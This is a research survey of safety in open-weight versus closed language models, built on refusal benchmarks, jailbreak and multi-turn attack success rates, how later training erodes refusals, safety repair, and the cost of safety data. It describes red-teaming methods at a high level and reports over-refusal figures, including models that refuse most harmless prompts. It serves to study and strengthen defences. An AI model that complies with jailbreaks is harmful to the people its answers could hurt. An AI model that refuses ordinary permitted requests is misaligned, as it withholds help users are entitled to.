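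Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B refused 74.4% of the hazardous questions and its closed Qwen3.6-Plus refused 79.1%, and their overall harm was almost the same. The open-weight model was better at distinguishing hazardous questions from harmless ones, refusing only 21.8% of the harmless questions compared with 56.8% for the closed model. Li and colleagues conclude that whether a model is open is a "poor predictor of safety" and that the developer's approach to safety matters far more.

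The surveys by Li and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and share several authors, so they are not fully independent. Li and colleagues also used one of the eight open-weight models they tested, a Qwen model, as the judge. The judge's ratings closely matched those of human experts, but they may have been lenient on the model's own answers.

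### Why the surveys disagree

Newer models tend to be safer, so a survey that compares old open-weight models with new closed ones will exaggerate the gap. In Nakao and Takemoto's survey, newer models had lower violation rates in both groups. Most of the closed models were recent, while the open-weight ones went back to Llama 3, from 2024. The one very old closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3%. Closed models still had lower rates than open-weight ones released at about the same time, so age does not explain the whole gap. SecureBio's survey also mixes old and new models, with some from as far back as 2022, and many of the models that seldom refused were old or small.

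Nakao and Takemoto estimated the separate effects of size and date among 45 open-weight models. An open-weight model of average size and date had a predicted violation rate of 69.2%. The predicted rate fell by 10.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in log size, and by 13.0 points for each standard deviation increase in recency. An open-weight model would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations above average in both to match the closed-model median of 23.7%. This rough extrapolation suggests that only an exceptionally large and recent open-weight model would be as safe as a typical closed one.

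This analysis could not include the closed models, because their developers do not publish their sizes. It also had no measure of capability, so it cannot show whether an open-weight model is less safe than its closed peer. Among the other surveys, *AgentAbstain* partly controls for capability by comparing groups with similar average accuracy. Saebo and colleagues report capability alongside refusal but do not match the models on it. SecureBio, ADL, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues do not adjust their averages for capability. Zhang and colleagues found that safety scores on text rose with general ability, so a survey whose open-weight models are less capable could find a safety gap that partly reflects the difference in capability.

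The mix of publishers also affects the averages. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found that each family had a distinct pattern of refusals that stayed stable across sizes and generations. Nakao and Takemoto seem to contradict this, since they found almost no difference between families after accounting for size and date. But they compared only four families and warn that the result is just suggestive.

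The two studies also disagree about Llama. Al Hasan and Biswas class it as cautious and prone to over-refusal, but it was the least safe family in the hospital simulation. Their study used public benchmarks of text prompts, whereas the hospital robot needed commands in a fixed computer format. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier research in which models that reliably refused in ordinary conversation were much weaker when they had to produce structured output. A family's reputation may therefore depend on the format used in testing.

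Results for a single model can vary as much by subject. In one set of Chen and colleagues' agent tasks, which included stealing credentials and weakening access permissions, direct attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70.0% of the time, but only 25.0% of the time when the request was for plainly malicious code. The model was less safe on that set than every closed model, including GPT-5.2, although it did better than GPT-5.2 across all types of work.

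The effect of language on the scores is harder to assess. SecureBio has yet to add prompts in languages other than English, while Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks include Flames, which is in Chinese. A Chinese developer that did most of its safety tuning in Chinese would probably do relatively better in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Since many leading open-weight models are Chinese, this could narrow that survey's gap between open and closed models, but the published averages combine the languages, so they don't show whether it does.

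Some of the gap comes from the services through which people use closed models. Nakao and Takemoto used the closed models through their developers' services and ran the open-weight ones on their own computers, so any filters in those services protected only the closed models. While SecureBio was finishing its study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added refusals to the service. The model still answered harmless prompts as readily as before. A survey run a few months earlier would have found a smaller gap, even with the same safety tuning in every model.

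Other software around a model can have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, refused 53.7% of hazardous questions on its own but only 12.1% inside WebThinker, a program that lets it search the web and write research reports. That drop of more than 40 points is about three times the difference in refusals between the survey's open-weight and closed groups.

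### How far open developers differ from one another

Most of these surveys gave the models one request at a time, but a real attacker can continue the conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the networking and security company Cisco, tested eight open-weight models both ways. It sent each model 1,024 single adversarial messages, then used another model that adapted its approach to the replies over longer conversations, usually of five to ten turns. Both tests measured the attack success rate.

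| Developer | Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Google | Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

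With single messages, all eight models were within 16 percentage points of one another. In conversations, the range was 67 points, wider than the 49-point gap between the closed and open-weight medians in the hospital simulation. The conversation test and the simulation are too different to compare exactly, but the choice of open-weight developer can evidently matter as much as the choice between open and closed models.

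Gemma's apparent lead in conversations is doubtful. It has only one billion parameters, and it resisted single messages less well than four of the other models. In Nakao and Takemoto's survey, where compliance took little skill, the same model had a violation rate above 80%. It may have withstood the long conversations mainly because it could not follow them or produce what the attacker wanted. The range among the other models is still 53 points.

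Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, both to run the attacks and to judge whether they succeeded, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable. But neither problem obviously favours one open developer over another.

The report attributes the differences to developers' priorities, inferred largely from their technical documents. The results fit that explanation better than one based on model size. In both tests, attacks succeeded far less often on Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b than on Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, which are much larger.

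## Training experiments that follow safety from stage to stage

A model with weak safeguards may have had little safety tuning, or later training may have weakened the tuning's effects. Most developers publish only the finished model, but developers of fully open models often also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at the end of each training stage. Testing the checkpoints in order shows when a model learned to refuse and whether later training made it refuse less.

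Pretraining contributes little to a model's safety. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares several model families stage by stage and reports that base models almost never refused harmful requests, while the instruction-tuned versions refused reliably.

### Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. Ai2 first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 939,344 prompts, about 12% of which involved safety or other requests that a model should decline. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The safety score is the average of six tests, and a higher score means a safer model.

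| Tülu 3 model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The two smaller models lost six to eight safety points after SFT, mostly during DPO. Even so, the final 8B model scored well above Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75.2), Meta's own assistant built on the same base, and above Qwen 2.5 7B (75.0) and Ministral 8B (56.2). The 70B model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (76.5) and slightly higher than Qwen 2.5 72B (87.0). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model with a similar average across all of Ai2's tests, scored 91.8 on safety, 3.5 points more than the 70B model.

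Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks. On DoAnythingNow, a test built from one well-known family of jailbreaks, the 8B model's score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 at the end of training. This drop accounts for 57% of the fall in the average. On HarmBench, which adds no jailbreak to its harmful requests, the score fell only from 98.4 to 94.7. The score rose by about three points on XSTest, which also checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound alarming.

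Two of the six tests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, come from the same projects as about 100,000 of the SFT prompts. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but a model trained on one project's prompts is still likely to do well on that project's test. Without these two tests, the 8B model averages 84, still ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B (77) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75), but the 70B model averages 86 and falls behind Qwen 2.5 72B (91). Ai2 kept no safety test out of development, so the 70B model's lead on the full set of tests may owe more to familiar tests than to better safety tuning.

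### Olmo 3

Ai2 added four such held-out tests for Olmo 3, a later family of fully open models that it trained from scratch. The appendix of *Olmo 3* (2025) reports safety results separately for each training stage of the Instruct models, which answer directly, and the Think models, which write out their reasoning first. The table below compares the 7B Instruct model with Qwen 3, IBM's Granite and Apertus, the Swiss national model. Higher is better in every column.

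| Model | DoAnythingNow | HarmBench | WildJailbreak: harmful refused | WildJailbreak: harmless answered | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after SFT | 90.0 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after DPO | 82.9 | 94.3 | 72.5 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, final | 75.2 | 94.9 | 69.1 | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B, thinking off | 81.2 | 74.2 | 21.2 | 99.3 | 83.5 |
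| Apertus 8B Instruct | 43.1 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 94.4 | 76.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 86.3 | 66.4 | 84.7 | 82.0 |

As with Tülu 3, later training weakened the model's resistance to jailbreaks but improved its refusal of plain harmful requests. The two WildJailbreak scores suggest that part of the apparent loss comes from the model becoming less likely to refuse disguised prompts in general, whether harmful or harmless. Between SFT and the final model, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell by 12 points, while answers to harmless requests in the same style rose by 10, so the average of the two scores only fell from 84.5 to 83.6.

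This explanation doesn't fully account for the 32B Instruct model's results. DPO cut its refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 83.5% to 51.5%, while the share of harmless prompts the model answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. The average of the two fell by almost 10 points, and reinforcement learning recovered less than half of that drop.

Olmo 3 7B Instruct did better than Qwen 3 8B on most of these tests. Its refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts was 48 points higher, but on StrongReject, one of the held-out tests, it led by less than five points. The StrongReject result is the better guide because Ai2 again used WildJailbreak data in training.

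After SFT, the 7B Think model refused only 23.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 80.9% for the Instruct model at the same stage. Later training raised the Think model's refusal rate to 39.0%. Two other open reasoning models of the same size, OpenThinker3 and OpenReasoning-Nemotron, refused less than 1% of these prompts. They also scored below 30 on HarmBench, so they rarely refused even direct harmful requests.

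### Unsafe answers in reasoning models

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, both public benchmarks. The unsafe rate is the share of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged to give substantive help with the request. The base model's rate was 39.0% on SORRY-Bench and 35.4% on AILuminate.

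| Stage | SORRY-Bench: Instruct | SORRY-Bench: Think | AILuminate: Instruct | AILuminate: Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| Final | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

SFT removed most of the unsafe answers in both branches, and DPO brought some of them back. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct model's SFT checkpoint a second time with the same settings, it scored 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% on AILuminate. The Instruct branch's overall change on SORRY-Bench is within the variation between runs, but the doubling on AILuminate is much larger than that variation. In Ai2's own tests, the Think model became slightly safer during DPO. Those tests relied mainly on jailbreaks and used a different judge, which may explain the disagreement.

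Latif and colleagues tested three closed models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, with the same judge and prompts. Their unsafe rates were 3.4% to 5.5% on SORRY-Bench and 2.5% to 4.3% on AILuminate. After SFT alone, the fully open Olmo 3 7B was about as safe as the closed models on requests without jailbreaks. By the end of training, its unsafe rate on AILuminate was more than twice the highest rate among the closed models. Olmo 3 7B is also far less capable than the closed models, so it may sometimes have failed to help only because it lacked the ability.

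The other five checkpoints are RL-Zero models, which Ai2 made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, for a model rewarded for following precise instructions, to 55.7%, for one trained on general tasks. The base model's rate was well below 55.7%, so reinforcement learning without earlier safety tuning can make a model more willing or more able to help with harm.

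The final Think model's unsafe rate was 3.7 points higher than the final Instruct model's on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points higher on AILuminate. Reasoning may not have caused the difference, because Ai2 trained the two branches on different data and with different objectives, either of which could have changed how often the models refuse. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its thinking on or off, which let Latif and colleagues test the same weights on the same requests in both modes.

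| Qwen3 size | Unsafe rate, thinking off | Unsafe rate, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rate rose at every size, although the increase at 8B could be due to chance (p = 0.05). When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful material in the written reasoning, which users of an open-weight model can read, the increases were 5 to 13 points and clearly not due to chance. This comparison isolates the effect of thinking before answering, but it can't show how training a model to reason affects its safety, because the Qwen3 models had already finished training.

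The appendix of *Olmo 3* allows a similar comparison, because Ai2 tested Qwen 3 with thinking on against its Think models and with thinking off against its Instruct models. The differences were much larger under jailbreaks. Turning thinking on lowered the DoAnythingNow score from 81.2 to 53.1 for the 8B model and from 87.7 to 59.0 for the 32B model, so the effect is not limited to very small models.

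Thinking does not necessarily make a model less safe. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about written safety rules, and gpt-oss-20b was among the models that best resisted Cisco's attacks. A model that has learned to reason only about completing tasks may use the extra thinking to work out how to complete a harmful task, though Latif and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Repairing a small reasoning model

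Latif and colleagues also tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model that Weibo built from Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 harmful prompts, with eight responses to each, 15.4% of VibeThinker's complete outputs were unsafe, compared with 10.5% of the Qwen model's. For the repair, they used only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless.

At each step, the method made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the copies' responses, giving high scores for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. The method then moved the weights towards the changes that had scored well, while pulling them back slightly towards their original values. Latif and colleagues also instructed the model to refuse harmful requests during training, but removed this instruction for the final test.

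The unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, slightly below the Qwen model's. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the original weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. A standard reinforcement learning method with 1,000 prompts produced almost no improvement, but the two methods had different data and budgets, so the comparison is not fair.

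The repair took more work than the small number of prompts suggests, because the full training run generated 90,000 responses for Claude to grade. The evidence is also preliminary, since Latif and colleagues repaired one model once and used the same Claude model to grade the training and judge the test. They had already used the test prompts to check earlier attempts, and they did not test separately for over-refusal. The result still suggests that a developer can recover some lost safety without giving up the reasoning ability it trained for.

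### Whether safety tuning costs capability

A developer would have a reason to do little safety tuning if it made a model worse at other things. Latif and colleagues cite earlier research in which stronger safety tuning reduced reasoning performance, an effect that Huang and colleagues called the "safety tax" in the title of a 2025 paper.

The experiments with open recipes mostly found no such loss of capability. Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT of the 8B Tülu 3 model without its safety data. The safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and the average of the other 11 tests also fell slightly, from 57.1 to 56.5. The largest improvement on any single test was 1.1 points, in mathematics. These models did not write long chains of reasoning, so the result does not rule out a safety tax on models that do.

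Ai2 ran a similar experiment on the preference data for Olmo 3. Removing the safety prompts lowered the average score on nine capability tests from 54.3 to 51.0. But the results were erratic, and adding more coding prompts, for example, cut the score on one coding test from 68.5 to 51.7. The experiment therefore doesn't show that safety prompts improve programming, though it also gives no sign that they made the model less capable.

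The increase in over-refusal is easier to find. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the 32B Think model, refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while answers to harmless ones fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. Many developers would accept that trade-off. The fully open K2-V2 model, which Ai2 tested for comparison, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

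Safety training can make a model less helpful, but developers can avoid much of this effect with well-chosen training examples. Lambert and colleagues found that contrastive prompts, harmless requests that resemble ones a model should decline, helped keep Tülu 3 from over-refusing. The case that safety training greatly reduces general ability is weaker, at least for models that answer directly.

### How ordinary training wears refusals away

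Refusals declined during the later training stages of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but those stages differed from SFT in several ways at once. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a controlled experiment on a 1B Olmo 2 model that had completed only a small part of its pretraining. They made six copies and trained each on a different final portion of pretraining text. All six then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general preferences.

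The measure was erosion, defined as

*E* = *R*(after SFT) − *R*(after later training),

where *R* is the refusal rate on harmful requests. In the copy whose last pretraining text came from the ordinary web, DPO removed 32.2 percentage points of refusal. In the copy that had read safety text last, it removed 24.0 points. After SFT, the two copies had refused about equally often, so a test at that stage would not have shown which one's refusals were more fragile.

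The protection was only partial, and the safety text had to come at the end of pretraining. The protection almost disappeared when safety text made up a tiny fraction of the pretraining data, as it would in a full-size model unless the developer used much more safety text. More generally, a routine preference dataset can remove a large share of a model's refusals without anyone intending it.

Tülu 3 lost far less safety during DPO than Lu and colleagues' models did, probably in part because Ai2's preference data included tens of thousands of safety prompts. Lu and colleagues used only UltraFeedback, a general dataset that did little to reinforce refusals. If this explanation is right, developers can prevent much of the loss by continuing safety tuning through every stage.

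Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers weakens safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that it improves reasoning without degrading safety, and supports the finding with a theoretical argument. Lu and colleagues found that a model lost refusals even while learning to compute greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety. In Tülu 3, this stage changed the safety average by −1.7, −0.7 and +1.2 points at the three sizes, which is consistent with a small effect that depends on the model and its earlier training. Lu and colleagues' model was very small and lightly trained, so it may have been unusually easy to disturb.

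SFT data can also weaken safety, even when none of it looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples responsible in the Tülu 3 SFT data. For each example in the data, they calculated a compressed version of its gradient, which describes how training on that example would change a model's weights. They compared these with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the 20% of examples that would push a model most strongly in the same direction. They then trained three small models on the rest and measured how often an automated jailbreak attack succeeded.

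| Model | All Tülu 3 data | Filtered by reading the text | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The middle column shows results after a language model read every example and removed the 20% it rated least safe. This hardly helped, so the damaging examples evidently did not look dangerous. Filtering by gradient lowered attack success for all three models and left their other abilities mostly unchanged. Mathematics solutions in which a program had crashed, arithmetic told as a story, and simple coding tasks were more common among the examples it removed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct examples may teach models to comply immediately, but they describe these patterns as suggestive and did not test them.

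The attack still succeeded at least 30% of the time after filtering, so removing these examples did not make the models robust. Tülu 3's experiments give another, smaller example of ordinary data reducing safety. When Lambert and colleagues left out WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the 8B model's safety average rose from 93.1 to 95.2, but its score on a test of chat quality fell from 12.4 to 7.5.

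### Never added or worn away

In the open recipes, leaving out safety tuning reduced safety more than later training did. Omitting the safety data lowered the 8B Tülu 3 model's safety score by 18.4 points, while the stages after SFT lowered it by 7.6. In Latif and colleagues' AILuminate test, SFT cut the Olmo 3 Instruct model's unsafe rate by 30.6 points, and the later stages raised it by 5.0. The controlled experiment by Lu and colleagues shows that later training can reduce safety much more when it contains little or no safety data.

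In some models with weak safety, the safety tuning never worked well. The Olmo 3 Think branch had low safety scores immediately after SFT, before any later stage could have reduced them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO alone to teach a small Portuguese-language model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the training measurements were almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 unseen harmful requests. DPO had taught it to rank a refusal above a harmful answer when given both, but it still began its own answers by complying.

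*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the Swiss model's latest version, attributes the model's main protection against malicious use to its limited capability rather than its safety tuning, although post-training improved its scores on tests of toxicity and bias. The protection from limited capability would shrink as later versions improved.

Lambert and colleagues tested Hermes 3 70B alongside Tülu 3 70B. Nous Research trained Hermes 3 from the same Llama 3.1 base model, but it scored only 57.9 on safety, compared with 88.3 for Tülu 3. Its HarmBench score was 54.7, so it often complied with plain harmful requests. Hermes 3 did not start from Meta's safety-tuned assistant, so losing Meta's tuning cannot explain these scores. Nous Research either did little safety tuning or did not preserve it through the rest of its training.

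NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B starts from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already safety-tuned. NVIDIA's further training lowered the safety average from 76.5 to 69.0. Nemotron did slightly better than Meta's model on HarmBench, but its DoAnythingNow score fell from 80.0 to 36.3.

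## What safety data and safety work cost

In the open training recipes, leaving out the safety data reduced safety more than anything later in training. Cost is one possible reason for leaving it out. Someone has to write or generate harmful prompts, label or write answers to them, supply expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, attack the model, check that it still answers harmless questions, and repeat much of this for the next model. Other models can now produce most of the prompts and labels cheaply, but specialists and persistent attackers are still expensive.

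### Meta's programme for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on a family of open-weight models, describes a safety programme that relied mainly on people. Meta collected 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning. It stopped collecting safety examples of this kind after a few thousand because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

Meta then collected preference data, more than 1.4 million comparisons covering helpfulness and safety. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and marked which was better and by how much. For safety, annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons, so the preferred answer was often still unsafe.

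Meta received the comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model becomes less accurate as the assistant it scores changes, so Meta had to buy new comparisons for each new version of the assistant.

More than 350 people attacked the models, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer from the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a wage of $18 an hour for crowd workers. At that rate, finding one failure would have cost $10 at first and $40 after the model improved. Ten hours of work from each of 350 people would have cost $63,000, and more at specialists' rates.

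Testing for over-refusal took much less work. Meta wrote 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous and trained a classifier to detect refusals. The model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts but a much larger share of these borderline ones.

### What a label costs

Meta did not publish what it paid, but other researchers have reported prices for preference labels. *Peering Through Preferences* used crowd workers. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) bought judgements from crowd workers and GPT-3.5 Turbo. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the price of human labels from Google Cloud's price list and left out the cost of training the annotators. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives prices in yuan and had three people label each pair.

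*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the data behind a family of reward models, gives the most detailed recent figures. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives broader market prices.

| Source | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|
| *Peering Through Preferences* | $0.17 | not given |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* | $0.36 | $0.002 |
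| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 | about ¥0.01 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10 to $0.70 | not given |
| Lambert | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 |

The Skywork project had fewer than 20 annotators, who spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair and completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. They labeled roughly 78,000 to 117,000 pairs, at a total cost of $8,000 to $82,000. These labels recorded general preferences. Safety labels may cost more because annotators have to apply a detailed policy and read disturbing material.

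In one experiment, Meta trained on about 100,000 safety samples. The same number of human labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000 at Skywork's prices, but $100,000 to more than $1 million at Lambert's. Meta's data would probably cost closer to the higher range, because Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and held conversations averaging almost four turns.

Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a specialist data company costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with many of the early batches discarded because of poor quality. Data companies favour large customers and well-known names. Their standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which makes it unsuitable for a fully open model.

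Model labels avoid most of these problems and can be of reasonable quality. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human labels on general helpfulness 72% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another 70% of the time. On summaries, the figures were 63% and 69%. However, *HRLAIF* found that a basic version of model labelling was right on only 56% of mathematics comparisons, little better than guessing. Neither result shows how well a model would label biological or chemical hazards.

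Published prices for expert-written safety data are scarce. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume $100 for each high-quality example, though they were considering reasoning and programming data. At that price, SecureBio's 542 biology prompts would have cost about $54,000, not counting the cost of writing model answers.

### How few examples basic refusal needs

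Teaching a model to refuse obviously harmful requests takes far less data than Meta collected. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite these as instructions and generate safe responses, which they reviewed by hand. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained three small models on each mixture.

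Without the safety examples, one model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made its responses substantially less harmful, with no clear loss of general ability. With 2,000 such examples, however, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless test prompts as dangerous.

Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on the original questions instead of the versions rewritten as instructions. These models complied more often when a harmful request came as an instruction, so a cheap safety dataset can fail simply because its prompts are too uniform.

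*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which were trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The researchers gathered about 41,000 distinct harmful instructions from 18 existing sources and wrote a safety policy for each of eight topics. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned about each instruction under the relevant policy and answered it. GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers kept only those with full marks on safety, relevance and accuracy. They then balanced the set across topics and sources, which left 1,000 examples.

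Training an 8B model on them took 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards. The table compares three distilled models, before and after this training, with the ordinary Instruct models of the same family and size. The safety score is the average share of answers judged safe on four tests, and the reasoning score is the average accuracy on five tests.

| Model | Safety: Instruct | Safety: distilled | Safety: after STAR-1 | Reasoning: Instruct | Reasoning: distilled | Reasoning: after STAR-1 |
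|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 44.9 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.0 | 68.4 | 96.1 | 51.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

The 7B model's reasoning score fell three points, while the 32B model's rose slightly. Part of that drop came from a mathematics test with only 30 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The safety gain was much larger and appeared at every model size. Careful selection of safety examples also mattered more than their number, since an earlier set of 40,000 raised the 7B model's safety score only to 70.6.

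Producing the 1,000 final examples took more work than their number suggests, since GPT-4o had to sort and score about 41,000 candidates. At Lambert's price of less than one cent per model judgement, those two steps would have cost less than $820, excluding DeepSeek-R1's answers and the researchers' time. Most laboratories that can train a model could afford this sum, and the 30-prompt repair of VibeThinker also suggests that small sets can restore some refusals.

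### What a small set misses

Models trained on ordinary refusal examples still answer many harmful requests. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model. After SFT on ordinary instructions, it answered 69.8% of plain harmful requests with harmful content. SFT with safety examples lowered this to 43.9%, though the rate was 50.3% when the requests were in other languages. When the safety examples included written reasoning, the rates fell to 14.1% and 7.8%, respectively.

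Better examples improved safety much more than simple refusals did, while barely reducing the model's usefulness. Hu and colleagues argue that models often learn to recognize the surface features of a harmful request without learning why it is harmful. Training on stock refusals would encourage this, and a developer that tested only plain English requests might not notice.

STAR-1 covers harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. It has no separate category for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the subjects that most interest government testers. Some dangerous requests in these fields would fall under crime, but a general policy against crime does not specify which questions about a pathogen an ordinary student might ask, and it takes a specialist to decide.

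The training also made the models refuse too many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the 1,000 harmful requests and added 915 of them to the training data. Averaged over two models, this raised the share of alarming-sounding but harmless prompts they answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered the safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. The extra examples were cheap, but balancing safety against unnecessary refusals takes repeated training and testing.

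Bianchi and colleagues did not test their models against adversarial attacks, and expected skilled attackers to get past the refusals. Wang and colleagues tested a set of jailbreaks, on which the 7B model's safety score rose from 50.0 to 87.6. But a fixed set is an easier test than a person or program that adapts to the model's replies, as Cisco found with long conversations.

Later training can weaken a model's refusals, so a small set of safety examples does not remain sufficient. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* found this weakening in models trained to handle images as well as text, and restored their safety by training them on a purpose-built safety dataset. Developers can't repair downloaded copies, so maintaining an open-weight model mostly means repeating the tuning and tests for each new release.

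### A budget for a university team

The table shows what a university team would pay for 10,000 preference pairs and 500 examples written by experts. It uses Skywork's and Lambert's prices for the pairs and Zhu and Kang's assumed $100 for each expert example. It compares each total with the computing costs that Zhu and Kang cite for two training runs: $360 for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, and $500,000 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a large open-weight reasoning model.

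| Data | Total cost | Compared with the $360 run | Compared with the $500,000 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human-labelled pairs, Skywork's prices | $1,000–$7,000 | 3–19 times | 0.2–1.4% |
| 10,000 human-labelled pairs, Lambert's prices | $10,000–$100,000 | 28–278 times | 2–20% |
| 10,000 model-labelled pairs | under $100 | under 0.3 times | under 0.02% |
| 500 expert-written examples | $50,000 | 139 times | 10% |

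For a team that only adapts an existing model, human data can easily cost more than the training. STAR-1's 45-minute training run used six hours of graphics-card time in total, which would cost $30 even at an assumed $5 an hour. Labelling data with a model removes most of the expense of human labelling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model as its annotator for this reason, although it does not present this as a full replacement for human judgement.

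The same data costs relatively little for a developer that trains a large model from scratch. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Even the most expensive item in the table would add less than 3% to that.

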